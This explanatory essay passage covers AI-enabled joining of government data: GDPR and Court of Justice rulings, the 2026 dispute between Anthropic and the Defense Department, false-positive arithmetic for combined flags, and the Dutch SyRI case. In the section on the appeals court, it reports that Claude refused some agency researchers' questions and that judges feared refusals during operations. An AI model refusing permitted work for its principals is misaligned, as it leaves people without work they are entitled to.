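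Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it must consider how the original and new purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the person might be affected. The health agency would therefore need a new justification to share its opioid flags, which is close to requiring new approval for every join. However, a member state can pass a law authorising the sharing if this is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security.

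An answer may also count as sensitive because of what it implies. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required declarations naming officials' partners to be published online. It ruled that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation get the same protection as data that state it. By this reasoning, a join that reveals a sensitive trait could be unlawful even if no single answer does.

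The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions, because it only calculated credit scores and the banks decided who got a loan. In another judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that runs a classifier and passes one bit to an agency could be in the same position if the agency nearly always acts on that bit. The outcome is less clear for five flags that each have a small influence, because the agency could say it didn't draw strongly on any of them.

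In February 2025, the court strengthened these rights by ruling that people can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed amending the rule on automated decisions and narrowing the definition of personal data. A separate directive covers police work, and national security is outside EU law. Barez, Friend and colleagues argue in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that democracies have long made such a "security exception" and that AI gives the authorities new tools to use under it.

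### A contract dispute over AI and surveillance

In 2026 a dispute about joining data in this way reached two American courts. The AI company Anthropic did not allow the Defense Department to use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He argued that AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

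According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the department's position was that it must be free to use technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that vendors should not dictate operations. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But if every step of buying and joining records is lawful, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out what Amodei described.

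President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She added that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. The judges therefore found it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during active operations.

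Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree.

Neither ruling settled whether agencies may use AI to join lawfully obtained data about Americans. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the EFF welcomed Lin's decision but argued that Congress should set the limits. Otherwise, people's privacy depends on closed-door negotiations between the military and a few companies, and on what those companies happen to refuse.

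### The case for joining data, and the case against it

Investigators can miss a threat because each agency holds only part of the evidence. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and that at least one had flown to the United States, but the FBI did not start looking for them until late August 2001. An American executive order of March 2025 directs federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records, on the similar grounds that agencies can miss waste and fraud when their records are kept apart.

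Joining answers can also protect innocent people. Suppose 10,000 people in the country of ten million commit a certain type of fraud, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags about 109,000 people, of whom only 8 percent are guilty. If a second agency's classifier is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, both flag only about 9,100 people, of whom 89 percent are guilty. But requiring both flags misses another 900 fraudsters. If both agencies use the same language model, the second flag will probably add much less information.

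The agencies don't have to exchange their lists to get this benefit. A secure system could compare the flags internally and release only the names that appear on both lists. Investigators would then never learn of nearly 99,000 innocent people whom the first classifier flagged. Reviewers could approve this comparison as a question of its own, which seems better than approving two classifiers and trusting that nobody will misuse the lists.

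The main objection is that a system built to make one comparison can make others. Schneier argues in *AI and Spying* that the need for people to listen to conversations has always limited mass spying. AI removes that limit and makes it possible to search records of past conversations in bulk. The same tool that finds people plotting a crime can find everyone who plans to attend a political protest. He adds that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. Barez and colleagues describe how the Chinese government has combined data from cameras, Wi-Fi and police checkpoints in Xinjiang to flag "risky" people and suppress dissent.

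SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, had several of the safeguards described above. An intermediary replaced names with pseudonyms, joined files from several agencies and ran a risk model on them. It passed on the identities of only the people the model had flagged, and had to delete the other data. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people in the files could check how it flagged people.
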